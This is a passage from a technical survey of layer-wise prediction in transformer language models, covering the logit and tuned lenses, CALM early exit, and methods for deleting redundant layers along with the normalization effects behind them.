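$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

The result is the prediction the model would give if all later layers added nothing.

Nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The top guesses were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then became words of the right grammatical type, and later good guesses. After "an aut", for example, the model favoured "autoreceptor" before switching to "autoregressive". The last layer's choice usually ranked high by the middle of the network, though often not first. The final guess was not always right. After "175", an intermediate layer suggested "million" and the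 last layer chose a comma, but the correct word was "billion".

The input disappeared faster than nostalgebraist expected. After a single layer, the hidden state read through the lens looked more like the final output than like the input token. An addendum to the post notes, however, that some input tokens, especially rare ones, remained fairly visible in later layers.

The post also shows that easy predictions don't always settle early. In one example, the text was "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", followed by a second sentence that again led up to "when people say". Copying the word from the first sentence looks easy, and GPT-2 did predict "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. In another example, a passage repeated itself exactly, and only the upper half of the network picked up the pattern, even after several repetitions. A model that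 stopped halfway would have got these tokens wrong. A stopping rule could have prevented this, depending on how confident the intermediate layers were in their wrong guesses, which the post doesn't examine.

Nostalgebraist doesn't propose early exit. He suggests in the post that there might be a better way to generate text from GPT models, but a comment below it explains that this meant giving the late layers the token that actually came next. Even that idea seemed premature to nostalgebraist after the plasma example. He also compares GPT-2's gradual refinement to Universal Transformers, a 2018 architecture that applies the same layer repeatedly. Elbayad and colleagues had already discussed it as a rival way to vary the amount of computation.

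The technique wasn't entirely new either. Another commenter pointed to a paper about BERT, published a few months earlier, that had applied the output layer to all hidden layers in essentially the same way. The post presents only a handful of passages, with no averages over a larger sample, so readers can't tell from it how often a prediction settles early.

### How often the prediction has settled

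Geva, Caciularu and colleagues supplied such averages in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). They mainly wanted to explain what feed-forward networks contribute to a prediction. They read hidden states through the unembedding, as the logit lens does, but cite an earlier paper by Geva for this rather than the logit lens blog post.

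A feed-forward network's output is a weighted sum of the vectors in its second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

The vectors $v_i$ are fixed after training, and the weights $m_i$ depend on the input. Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the unembedding to see which tokens it favours. One vector in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", for example. If $e_w$ is the unembedding's vector for token $w$, adding $m_i v_i$ to the hidden state multiplies that token's probability, before rescaling, by

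$$\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i).$$

In a 16-layer model called WikiLM, the highest exponent that a token received as it rose to the top for good averaged 1.2, which makes a token 3.3 times as likely relative to one with an exponent of zero. Tokens that were losing the top position got exponents near zero on average. The model thus seems to work mostly by promoting some candidates, while the others fall behind.

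Geva and colleagues define a saturation event as the point at which the model's final prediction ranks first and stays first through the remaining layers. They recorded the layer where this happened for 10,000 examples from Wikipedia text. In WikiLM, 35% of predictions had saturated by layer 8 of 16, and 15% saturated only at the last layer. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model, only 12% had saturated by layer 12, and 34% saturated at the last layer.

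These counts give an upper limit on what early exit could save if every token exited as soon as its prediction settled. The average prediction settled at layer 9.9 in WikiLM, which would allow a saving of 38%, and at layer 19.7 in GPT-2, which would allow 18%. The limit applies only to predictions read through the model's own unembedding, since a classifier trained for a particular layer might produce the same prediction earlier. Even so, the GPT-2 figure is modest compared with what the logit lens post suggests.

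Geva and colleagues then built an exit rule and tested it on WikiLM, because GPT-2 offered less to save. The rule works as follows.

1. Sort the vectors $v_i$ into 200 clusters of similar vectors.
2. For each of about 9,000 examples, note which clusters contain the ten strongest contributions at every layer.
3. For each layer, keep one collection of these cluster sets for examples that had settled there and another for examples that had not.
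4. For a new token, compare its own clusters with both collections after each layer, and stop when they overlap more with the settled ones.

On the remaining examples, the rule gave the same prediction as the full model 94.1% of the time and saved 3.2 of the 16 layers (20%), about half of the possible saving. As a comparison, Geva and colleagues trained ordinary logistic classifiers on the hidden state, without using their analysis of feed-forward vectors. These reached 94.4% with 3.0 layers saved. The classifiers' accuracy varied more between runs, but on average the rule based on the analysis did no better. Geva and colleagues describe the two methods as on par and take the result mainly as further evidence that the vectors play the role they had proposed.

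A 94% match is also too low for generating long texts. About one token in seventeen would differ, and each difference changes the context for every later token. The test covered only single predictions, so it didn't address these accumulating differences or the missing keys and values.

### CALM: how much an early exit may change the text

In July 2022, Schuster and colleagues at Google and MIT addressed the problem of whole texts with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM). They used a version of T5, Google's encoder-decoder model, with eight decoder layers. They trained every decoder layer to predict the next token, as Elbayad had done, but gave more weight to the later layers.

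They began by testing how much computation they could save with a perfect stopping rule. In a news summarization task, each token exited at the first layer whose top choice matched the last layer's. The model used an average of 1.53 of its eight layers per token. It scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Errors in this test could come only from copying hidden states to the skipped layers, so copying does almost no harm. Each skipped layer computed its own keys and values from the copied state. When the researchers copied the finished keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02.

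A real system can't consult the last layer before deciding to skip it. Schuster and colleagues compared three measures of confidence.

- **Softmax response** is the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities.
- **Hidden-state saturation** is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of two successive layers. If the state has stopped changing, the prediction probably has too.
- **A trained classifier** estimates from the hidden state whether the current top choice agrees with the last layer's.

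They also let the threshold fall as the text goes on, because an early mistake affects more of the text than a late one.

The main novelty is the way CALM sets the threshold. A user chooses how far the text may differ from the full model's on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and CALM aims to satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbb{E}[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})] \le \delta\big) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

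Here $D$ measures the difference between the two texts, $\delta$ is the tolerance, and $\epsilon$ is the accepted risk of choosing a bad threshold, which the researchers set to 5%. The software starts with a strict threshold, runs the model on $n$ sample prompts, and measures the average difference $\widehat E$. As long as $\widehat E$ is below $\delta$, it computes

$$p = e^{-2n(\delta-\widehat E)^2}.$$

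If $p$ is at most 0.05, the threshold passes and the software tries a looser one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed, or uses the full model if none did. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10, a measured difference of 0.05 gives a $p$ of 0.007 and passes. A difference of 0.07 is also below the tolerance, but it gives a $p$ of 0.17 and fails, because a sample of this size could show a difference that small by chance even if the true difference were above 0.10. In practice the researchers used a somewhat tighter formula.

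The guarantee covers only the average over prompts that resemble the sample, so a single answer can still differ a lot, and the guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions. Anyone who has human-written answers can instead limit how much worse the early-exit text scores against them.

The table shows the average number of decoder layers and the estimated speedup for each measure, with a tolerance of 0.25 relative to the full model's text.

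| Confidence measure | Summaries: layers | Speedup | Translation: layers | Speedup | Short answers: layers | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 2.62 | 2.57 | 1.76 | 2.83 | 1.03 | 1.88 |
| Hidden-state saturation | 7.97 | 1.01 | 2.84 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Trained classifier | 4.51 | 2.04 | 2.97 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.11 |

At a stricter tolerance of 0.1, the model with softmax response still generated summaries 1.41 times as fast and translations 2.01 times as fast. The largest speedup in the main results was 3.53 times, for summaries that were allowed to score up to 0.05 worse when compared with human-written ones.

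As in Elbayad's experiments, the confidence measure that saves the most layers requires scoring the whole vocabulary each time. With that measure, the decoder did about twice as much arithmetic as the full model for the summaries in the table, and it was faster only because the scoring can run in parallel with the next layer. The speedups are estimates from 200 examples on Google's TPUs. At the stricter tolerance, the trained classifier used 7.16 of eight layers for summaries but still made generation 1.42 times as fast. Skipping a tenth of the layers can account for a factor of 1.12 at most, so something else in the implementation must have contributed.

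Schuster and colleagues cite Geva for saturation events, which they give as one motivation for their work. They credit the same paper when they introduce the hidden-state measure, which did worst on summaries and often did worse than a model that used a fixed number of layers. This measure is a much cruder test than Geva's rule, because a hidden state can keep changing long after the top token has settled. They name the Depth-Adaptive Transformer as the design closest to theirs, and their reference list doesn't include the logit lens post.

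Judging by the dates, Geva's findings seem to have encouraged the project but not started it. Schuster and Fisch had already published an early-exit method for classification, with statistical guarantees, in 2021. Geva and colleagues cite that work and thank Schuster for feedback, so the two groups were also in contact.

### The tuned lens

Meanwhile, the logit lens worked poorly on many models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's open family of models, and tried to repair it by keeping the model's last layer. Belrose and colleagues show that this helped only partly. For a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, the repaired lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In small versions of BLOOM and OPT, more than half of the layers had the same problem: the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

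The logit lens was also biased. Over a large amount of text, a faithful lens should give each token the same average probability as the last layer does, but in most layers of GPT-Neo the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the output of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters differs from that of one with 12 billion by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations for the logit lens's errors at earlier layers. First, the logit lens leaves out what the later layers add, which may be far from zero on average, and the model can come to rely on this constant. Second, the hidden state's coordinates change their meaning somewhat from layer to layer, so the unembedding, which fits the last layer, decodes earlier ones less accurately. Outlier dimensions contribute to this mismatch. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in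 the hidden states from then on. Since outliers are unevenly distributed across layers, the unembedding may depend on a large value that an earlier layer doesn't have yet.

The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the model, to bring the prediction as close as possible to the last layer's, whether or not that is correct. The lens is therefore not rewarded for learning facts that are missing from the model. Training $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for every layer took less than an hour on eight GPUs. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout.

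A learned map could still do some of the later layers' work instead of only reading what is already in the hidden state. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in one layer's hidden state of a Pythia model that most affected the lens's output, then erased each of them from the model's hidden state. Directions that had a larger effect on the lens's output also had a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. So the lens relies on information that the model uses, though this doesn't prove that the model has already turned that information into a prediction at that layer.

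The tuned lens paper presents its method as a tool for analysis and makes no claims about speed. If the lens were used for early exit in a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000, applying its matrix would take about a twelfth of the arithmetic of an ordinary layer. But scoring the vocabulary would take about as much as a whole layer, so checking after every layer would cancel much of the computation saved by exiting early.

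By this time interpretability researchers were also borrowing ideas from early exit. Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as an early-exit technique. They take from CALM and DeeBERT the idea that predictions on easy examples settle in early layers, and use it to measure an example's difficulty by counting the layers before the top prediction stops changing. Across eleven tasks, examples that needed more layers tended to be ones Pythia 12B had learned later in training.

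Danny Halawi and colleagues reported that when a prompt contains examples with false answers, intermediate layers are often less affected by them than the last layer is. Belrose and colleagues later found the same with the tuned lens in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. In such cases, a stopping rule designed to match the last layer, like Geva's and most of CALM's, would count the better answer as an error.

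In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues repeated Veit's 2016 experiment on Pythia 6.9B, which had not been trained with dropped layers. They removed each of its 32 layers in turn. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other barely raised perplexity. Leaving out one layer saves only 3% of the computation, but Gromov and colleagues later removed many at once.

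## 2024 to 2026: removing whole layers from trained models

Belrose and colleagues had found that removing almost any single layer from Pythia 6.9B did little harm. If a model can lose many layers at once, deleting them permanently has two advantages over early exit. The deleted weights take up no memory, and every token passes through the same remaining layers, so no keys or values are missing. In March 2024, three groups published methods for deleting about a quarter or more of a large language model's layers.

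Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) had a scientific question as well as a practical one in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They asked how a model stores knowledge in its weights. They reasoned that if a model still answers factual questions after losing a layer, it didn't need that layer's weights to store the answers. They thank a 2023 competition in efficient language models for getting them started.

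### The argument from the residual stream

Gromov and colleagues start from the fact that the final hidden state is a sum. If $x^{(0)}$ is a token's first hidden state and $f(x^{(\ell)},\theta^{(\ell)})$ is what layer $\ell$, with weights $\theta^{(\ell)}$, adds to the stream, the state after $L$ layers is

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f(x^{(\ell)},\theta^{(\ell)}).$$

Each layer computes its term from the output of the layers below, so removing one term also changes the later ones. This can noticeably change the total, even when there are many terms. Deleting layer $\ell-1$ means that layer $\ell$ receives $x^{(\ell-1)}$ instead of the $x^{(\ell)}$ it was trained on, which does little harm only if the two are nearly the same. Likewise, deleting a block of $n$ layers does little harm only if the block's input resembles its output. The researchers also expected deep layers to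 be easier to delete than early ones, since a change early in the network affects every layer after it.

In a footnote, the researchers write that the logit lens and tuned lens results strongly suggest that hidden states change slowly from layer to layer. The footnote also mentions an independent line of reasoning that had led to networks that treat depth as a continuous quantity. In an appendix, they add that the tuned lens's predictions converge with depth, which they call very suggestive that deeper layers could be removed.

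They measure the change across a block by the angle between the two hidden states of a text's last token, $T$:

$$d(x^{(\ell)},x^{(\ell+n)}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)}\cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x_T^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x_T^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right).$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite ones. A cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of 11.5 degrees and a distance of about 0.064.

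### Deleting a block and healing the gap

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the number of layers to delete, $n$.
2. Run sample text through the model and calculate the average distance across every possible block of $n$ layers.
3. Delete the block with the smallest distance and connect the layers on either side of it.
4. If necessary, heal the model with a short fine-tuning run.

The researchers healed the models with QLoRA, a method from Dettmers and colleagues that stores the model's weights in 4 bits and trains only small added matrices. They trained on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Llama 2's original training used more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing used less than 0.02% as much text. Every experiment fit on one 40 GB GPU.

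They tested seven models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many school and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. As they deleted more layers, accuracy stayed nearly level and then fell abruptly to chance. The table gives the approximate share of layers they had deleted when accuracy fell.

| Models | Layers in the full model | Share deleted when MMLU collapses |
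|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 32 | 25% |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | 20% |

Llama-2-70B could thus lose up to about 40 of its 80 layers. Healing helped only modestly on MMLU but mattered more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Accuracy on BoolQ also stayed level before dropping suddenly.

In most of the models, the smallest distances were across deep blocks, while blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. This suggested an even simpler method of deleting the deepest layers except the last one. Removing 20 of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers this way means deleting layers 60 to 79. The simpler method did badly without healing, but after healing, its results on MMLU, BoolQ and ordinary text were close to those of the method based on distances. An engineer who plans to heal the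 model therefore gains little from measuring distances, and can choose which layers to delete without running the full model.

### Block influence and a replacement network

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, had posted a similar method while Gromov and colleagues were finishing their paper. Half of them worked at the Chinese AI company Baichuan, and the group's stated aim was to make large models cheaper to deploy with a simpler method than existing ones, some of which require gradients. They give each layer $i$ a block influence score,

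$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\left[\frac{X_{i,t}\cdot X_{i+1,t}}{\lVert X_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert X_{i+1,t}\rVert}\right],$$

which is one minus the average cosine similarity between its input $X_{i,t}$ and output $X_{i+1,t}$ over all tokens $t$ of a sample. They then delete the layers with the lowest scores, which don't have to be neighbours. They motivate the score with their own measurements and an argument about normalization. Their references include earlier studies of redundancy in BERT's attention heads and neurons, but neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens.

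Men and colleagues also found that the last layer matters unusually much. Deleting it raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention part raised perplexity to 7.65, while deleting only its feed-forward network raised it to 12.35. They conclude that this feed-forward network is effectively part of the unembedding. Gromov and colleagues similarly suspect that the last layer is indispensable for the same reason that the tuned lens needs a learned map.

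Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, also wanted to make deployment cheaper. Their method, LLM-Streamline, uses 500 text samples to find the block of layers whose input and output have the highest cosine similarity. It then replaces the block with a small network, trained on 30,000 samples to reproduce the block's output from its input. They argue that imitating the missing layers is easier than training the remaining layers to take over their function, as healing does. On Llama-2-7B, most of the replacement networks they tried gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning with added matrices, and training them took about half as much GPU memory.

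### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

MMLU scores understate the damage to these models. Gromov and colleagues also measured loss on web text, which rose steadily as they deleted layers, even after healing. In the healed models, loss did not jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. ShortGPT's results in the table show the same mismatch for a Llama-2-7B that was already quantized with GPTQ and received no training after the deletions.

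| Layers kept | Perplexity | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 9.44 | 42.31 | 1.06 |
| 27 | 11.42 | 43.17 | 1.10 |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.68 | 1.16 |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35 | 1.19 |

With nine layers gone, perplexity was five times as high, but the MMLU score was slightly better than before.

To find out which abilities suffer, Gromov and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Scores on both fell as soon as they deleted any layers. The researchers suggest that early layers store knowledge and deep layers do more complicated computation, such as reasoning.

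Another possibility is that pruned models make small errors that build up over a long answer. Men and colleagues favour this explanation for their results. After ShortGPT removed about a quarter of Llama-2-7B's layers, the model's score on XSum, a summarization task, fell from 19.40 to 0.67, while its MMLU score fell only from 45.39 to 43.96. The 13-billion-parameter version's XSum score fell much less, from 23.45 to 17.59.

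Accumulating errors can't explain everything, because HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test and doesn't require the model to write anything. Gromov and colleagues also had the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy again stayed level over a range of deletions. This is fairly weak evidence against accumulation, because the written steps evidently weren't helping the model. With all its layers, it scored only about 43% using them, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

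The GSM8K results in LLM-Streamline are worse still. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with about a quarter of its parameters removed. Accuracy is the average over 12 multiple-choice tests, and the last column averages GSM8K, XSum and StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several facts to answer.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | Stability | GSM8K | Three generation tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
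| Full model | 49.2 | 100 | 16.5 | 32.0 |
| Layers deleted, no replacement | 44.0 | 73.2 | 1.97 | 19.5 |
| Feed-forward network as replacement | 45.8 | 83.7 | 2.16 | 22.4 |
| Transformer layer as replacement | 45.2 | 82.7 | 1.82 | 24.7 |

Chen and colleagues report that their method keeps 93% of the model's performance on classification and 77% on generation. For this model, the two figures come from different replacement networks, and the 77% is an average that includes a loss of nearly nine-tenths on GSM8K. In Llama-2-13B, the GSM8K score fell from 29.0 to at most 4.7. The paper also reports that longer training gradually restored some of the mathematical ability.

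Even the multiple-choice scores are partly luck. On one reading test with 3,498 questions, deleting layers turned 305 right answers into wrong ones and 353 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 36.9%, although nearly a fifth of the results had changed. Most changes were on questions where the full model had been unsure. Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring stability, the share of questions whose result, right or wrong, stays the same after deletion, with more weight on those where the full model was confident. By that measure, deleting layers without replacing them looks considerably worse than it does by accuracy.

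### What deletion saves

Removing nine of a model's 32 layers should make it up to 1.39 times as fast. In the test by Men et al., the quantized Llama-2-7B became 1.19 times as fast, so it achieved only about half of the possible gain.

Quantization saves much more memory than deleting layers, with a smaller loss of quality. In experiments by Men et al., rounding Llama-2-7B's weights to 4 bits lowered its MMLU score from 45.4 to 44.9 and cut the memory for weights to about a quarter. Deleting layers that held 27.1% of the parameters lowered the score to 44.0. Doing both gave a score of 42.4 when quantization came first and 41.2 when deletion came first. But deleting layers also reduces arithmetic and the size of the KV cache, which 4-bit weights alone do not.

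Depth pruning also competes with width pruning, which keeps all the layers but makes them narrower. With about 25% of the parameters removed, ShortGPT kept 91.6% of Llama-2-13B's average score, while the width-pruning methods LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT kept 70.7% and 63.2%. Men and colleagues conclude that models have more redundancy in depth than in width. However, their comparison leaves out the training that LLM-Pruner normally applies after pruning. The gap also depends on the tests. On LLM-Pruner's own set, the older LLaMA-13B scored 61.98 with ShortGPT and 61.79 with LLM-Pruner, compared with 64.97 for the full model.

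Width pruning usually needs more repair, because it changes the shape of the matrices. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's 2024 Minitron work on this point. Minitron combines pruning with distillation, where a smaller model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. Gromov and colleagues point out that distillation takes far more computation than their method, because the large model has to process a lot of text. LLM-Streamline uses a limited form of distillation, training its replacement network to imitate only the deleted block.

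An engineer could also use a smaller model instead of pruning a larger one. Chen and colleagues compared pruned versions of Llama-2-7B with two smaller models that other groups had trained from scratch, and found that performance rose roughly in line with the number of parameters in both groups. Pruning up to 25% of the model therefore gave about the quality expected of an ordinary model of the same size. Pruning mainly saves the cost of training that smaller model, and Yun and colleagues recommend it when no suitable smaller version exists.

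### Why a readable prediction doesn't make the later layers dispensable

Suppose the logit lens recovers a 32-layer model's final prediction at layer 20. Layers 21 to 32 may still do useful work, for several reasons.

A lens reading applies to one token, but deleting a layer affects every token. In the 24-layer GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, a third of the predictions settled only at the last layer. Nostalgebraist's plasma example shows that even copying a word from earlier in the text can depend on late layers. When a token's prediction settles early, that is a reason to skip the remaining layers for that token, if the software can recognize such tokens in time.

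The top token's probability can also change a lot after the model has settled on it. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 at layer 20 and 0.8 at layer 32, it may rank first at both, but the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.22. If every token in a text behaved like this, perplexity would be 2.5 without the later layers and 1.25 with them. This could partly explain why a pruned model keeps its multiple-choice score while its loss rises.

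Layers 21 to 32 refine the current prediction and also supply keys and values for later tokens. A lens that reads only the next-token prediction can miss information used to predict later words. How much this matters depends on the model. In CALM, which Schuster and colleagues had trained for early exit, copying hidden states into the skipped layers did almost no harm.

All three methods use cosine similarity to choose layers, but a layer whose input and output are very similar can still affect the model's predictions. With a cosine of 0.98, the layer can have added a vector at right angles to its input and a fifth as long, which is enough to reverse the order of two candidate tokens with close scores. Outlier dimensions make the measure even less reliable. Timkey and van Schijndel had found that one to three coordinates can supply nearly all of the cosine similarity between hidden states,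 so two states may look almost identical although most of their other coordinates have changed. Yun and colleagues warn that layers with similar hidden states do not necessarily perform the same function.

### Different tests find different layers redundant

Two papers from 2026 question whether a model has a fixed set of redundant layers. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) deleted seven or nine layers from three models with 8 billion parameters. They chose the layers either to keep perplexity on web text low or to preserve the model's preference for the right answers to commonsense questions. They call each combination of sample data and objective a calibration configuration, and for each one they tried seven search methods, from scoring every layer once to elaborate searches over combinations of layers.

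Calibration on perplexity mostly removed a run of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while calibration on questions removed layers that were more spread out. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without the nine of its 36 layers that the simplest search chose to remove. Perplexity is averaged over three sets of text, and accuracy over six reasoning and reading tests.

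| Qwen3-8B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.64 | 74.09 |
| Nine layers deleted to protect perplexity | 32.42 | 54.72 |
| Nine layers deleted to protect answers | 54,071 | 53.30 |

A model that could no longer predict ordinary text scored only 1.4 points lower on the tests than one that still could. The version calibrated on questions did no better on questions.

Kim and colleagues argue in their title that calibration matters more than search. This holds for perplexity and for which layers the search selects, but not for accuracy. Changing the calibration configuration shifted average accuracy by up to 5.76 points, and changing the search method by up to 7.51, but more elaborate searches didn't reliably help. For LLaMA3-8B with seven layers deleted, one-time scoring took nine minutes and gave 58.0% accuracy. The best search took 71 minutes and gave 60.9%, and another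 took nearly four hours and gave 60.1%.

Kim and colleagues changed the data and the objective together, so their experiment can't show how much the data matter on their own. Other results suggest that the objective matters more, at least for methods based on similarity. Chen and colleagues found that cosine similarity selected the same layers with different training texts, while selection by perplexity depended heavily on the text. Yun and colleagues' similarity method also chose the same layers with web text as with Wikipedia, and with anywhere from 32 to 512 samples.

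Yun and colleagues instead compared models by averaging the cosine similarity between the hidden states at every pair of layers. The average was about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 in Qwen3-14B (converted from the logarithmic score they report). In Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, layers mainly resembled their neighbours, while in Qwen3 models even distant layers were fairly similar. Gromov and colleagues had already noticed unusual clusters of similar early layers in the first Qwen models, which tolerated the fewest deletions.

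Their method, LoRP, therefore groups similar layers into two to four clusters, using more clusters when similarity is spread widely. It deletes the most redundant layer from each cluster, then makes any remaining deletions from whichever cluster still has the highest internal similarity. It always keeps the model's first and last layers. The next table compares LoRP with earlier methods after each removes seven layers, without healing or replacement networks. Shortened LLaMA selects layers by their effect on perplexity.

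| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, perplexity | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.50 | 67.8 | 13.69 | 68.1 |
| ShortGPT | 67.21 | 57.1 | 262.67 | 51.5 |
| LLM-Streamline | over 2,000 | 42.6 | 229.11 | 54.1 |
| Shortened LLaMA | 18.60 | 49.4 | 21.06 | 54.9 |
| LoRP | 41.95 | 57.2 | 27.92 | 56.7 |

Knowing how similarity is distributed helped on Qwen3, where LoRP scored five points higher than ShortGPT, but made practically no difference to accuracy on Llama. Selecting layers by perplexity gave the lowest perplexity on both models but lower accuracy than LoRP.

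LLM-Streamline's selection scored higher on Llama-3.1-8B with nine layers deleted (52.0%) than with seven. It picks a new block for each number of layers. The seven-layer block had high similarity but presumably included something the model needed.

Even the best method here lowered scores by more than ten points after removing about a fifth of the layers. That seems much worse than Gromov and colleagues' results on Llama 2. They had suspected that longer training leaves less redundancy, but this comparison doesn't prove that newer models have fewer redundant layers, because the tests differ and nobody healed these models. Yun and colleagues didn't test GSM8K or other multi-step mathematics, and Kim and colleagues' reasoning tests are also multiple-choice, so neither paper shows whether better layer selection would prevent the losses in LLM-Streamline's generation tests.

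### Why deep layers change so little

Gromov and colleagues raise the possibility that if models can lose deep layers, training may be failing to make good use of them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) addresses the same concern. Most explanations start with where the model applies normalization. BERT uses Post-LN, which normalizes the residual stream after every addition. Most current language models use Pre-LN, which normalizes only the copy that goes into each attention or feed-forward part and lets the stream grow.

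Men and colleagues show what this does to similarity. In a Pre-LN model with random weights, the hidden state's length grows in proportion to the square root of the number of layers, while each layer's contribution stays about the same size. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current state. The cosine similarity between the states after $L$ and $L+1$ layers is then

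$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}},$$

which is 0.71 after one layer, 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after 31. Deep layers look redundant by this measure even though each adds as much as the first. The argument strictly applies only before training, but Men and colleagues found the same high similarity in trained models.

*Mix-LN* (2024) tested the effect of normalization by training small LLaMA-style models with Pre-LN and with Post-LN. With Pre-LN, layers became more similar with depth, and deleting almost any layer after the first did negligible harm to a model with 130 million parameters. With Post-LN, the early layers were similar and the deeper ones became increasingly distinct. The paper identifies Pre-LN as the root cause of ineffective deep layers. That is a strong claim given the size of these models, though the paper also found consistent patterns in larger open models.

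This probably resolves a contradiction that puzzled Gromov and colleagues. Hassan Sajjad and colleagues had found higher similarity in the early layers of BERT-like models, the opposite of Gromov's result. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the smaller size of those models explains the difference, but BERT also uses Post-LN, and its pattern matches the one in *Mix-LN*. Sajjad and colleagues still got the best results by deleting the final layers, which is further evidence that similarity is an imperfect guide to which layers a model needs.

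*The Curse of Depth*, a 2025 paper, named the problem. As *IMU-1* (2026) summarizes it, the accumulated effects of normalization suppress the later layers' contributions. The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so layer 25 receives an input one-fifth as large. This is meant to keep the residual stream from growing so large that later layers' additions have little effect. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the diagnosis by comparing Pre-LN models of different depths. The deeper models had higher variance in the final hidden state, and their layers were less effective on average.

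LayerNorm Scaling has a mixed record as a remedy. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not improve three measures of how much a model uses its depth, and that it seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Depth-grown models, which start training with few layers and gain more along the way, relied more on their later layers, with or without LayerNorm Scaling.

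Other kinds of additional training don't seem to solve the problem. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) examined Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It used cosine similarity and the logit lens to estimate how many layers contribute substantially, and found unused depth across model sizes, training methods and task difficulties. Both measures have the weaknesses described above, and the paper calls for measures that are better validated.

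Some designers have returned to Post-LN, which earlier developers abandoned because it made training unstable. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, attribute the instability to how the residual connection weakens gradients in deep networks, and replace that connection with a different kind of shortcut. Their design, KEEL, trained stably with more than 1,000 layers and outperformed Pre-LN at every depth they compared, from 64 to 1,024 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that ordinary Post-LN failed to train at 192 layers or more, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96, and Pre-LN stopped improving after 256. If such designs make every layer useful, engineers will have fewer layers to remove after training.

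## 2023 to 2026: early exit in generating models, and speculative decoding

Early exit, unlike deletion, keeps all the layers available for tokens that need them. CALM did this in 2022 in a model with eight decoder layers. Larger models usually run on servers that process many requests together, where skipping layers often saves little time. Speculative decoding has been a more dependable use of early predictions. The early layers propose tokens, and the full model checks them.

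### Why skipping layers doesn't always save time

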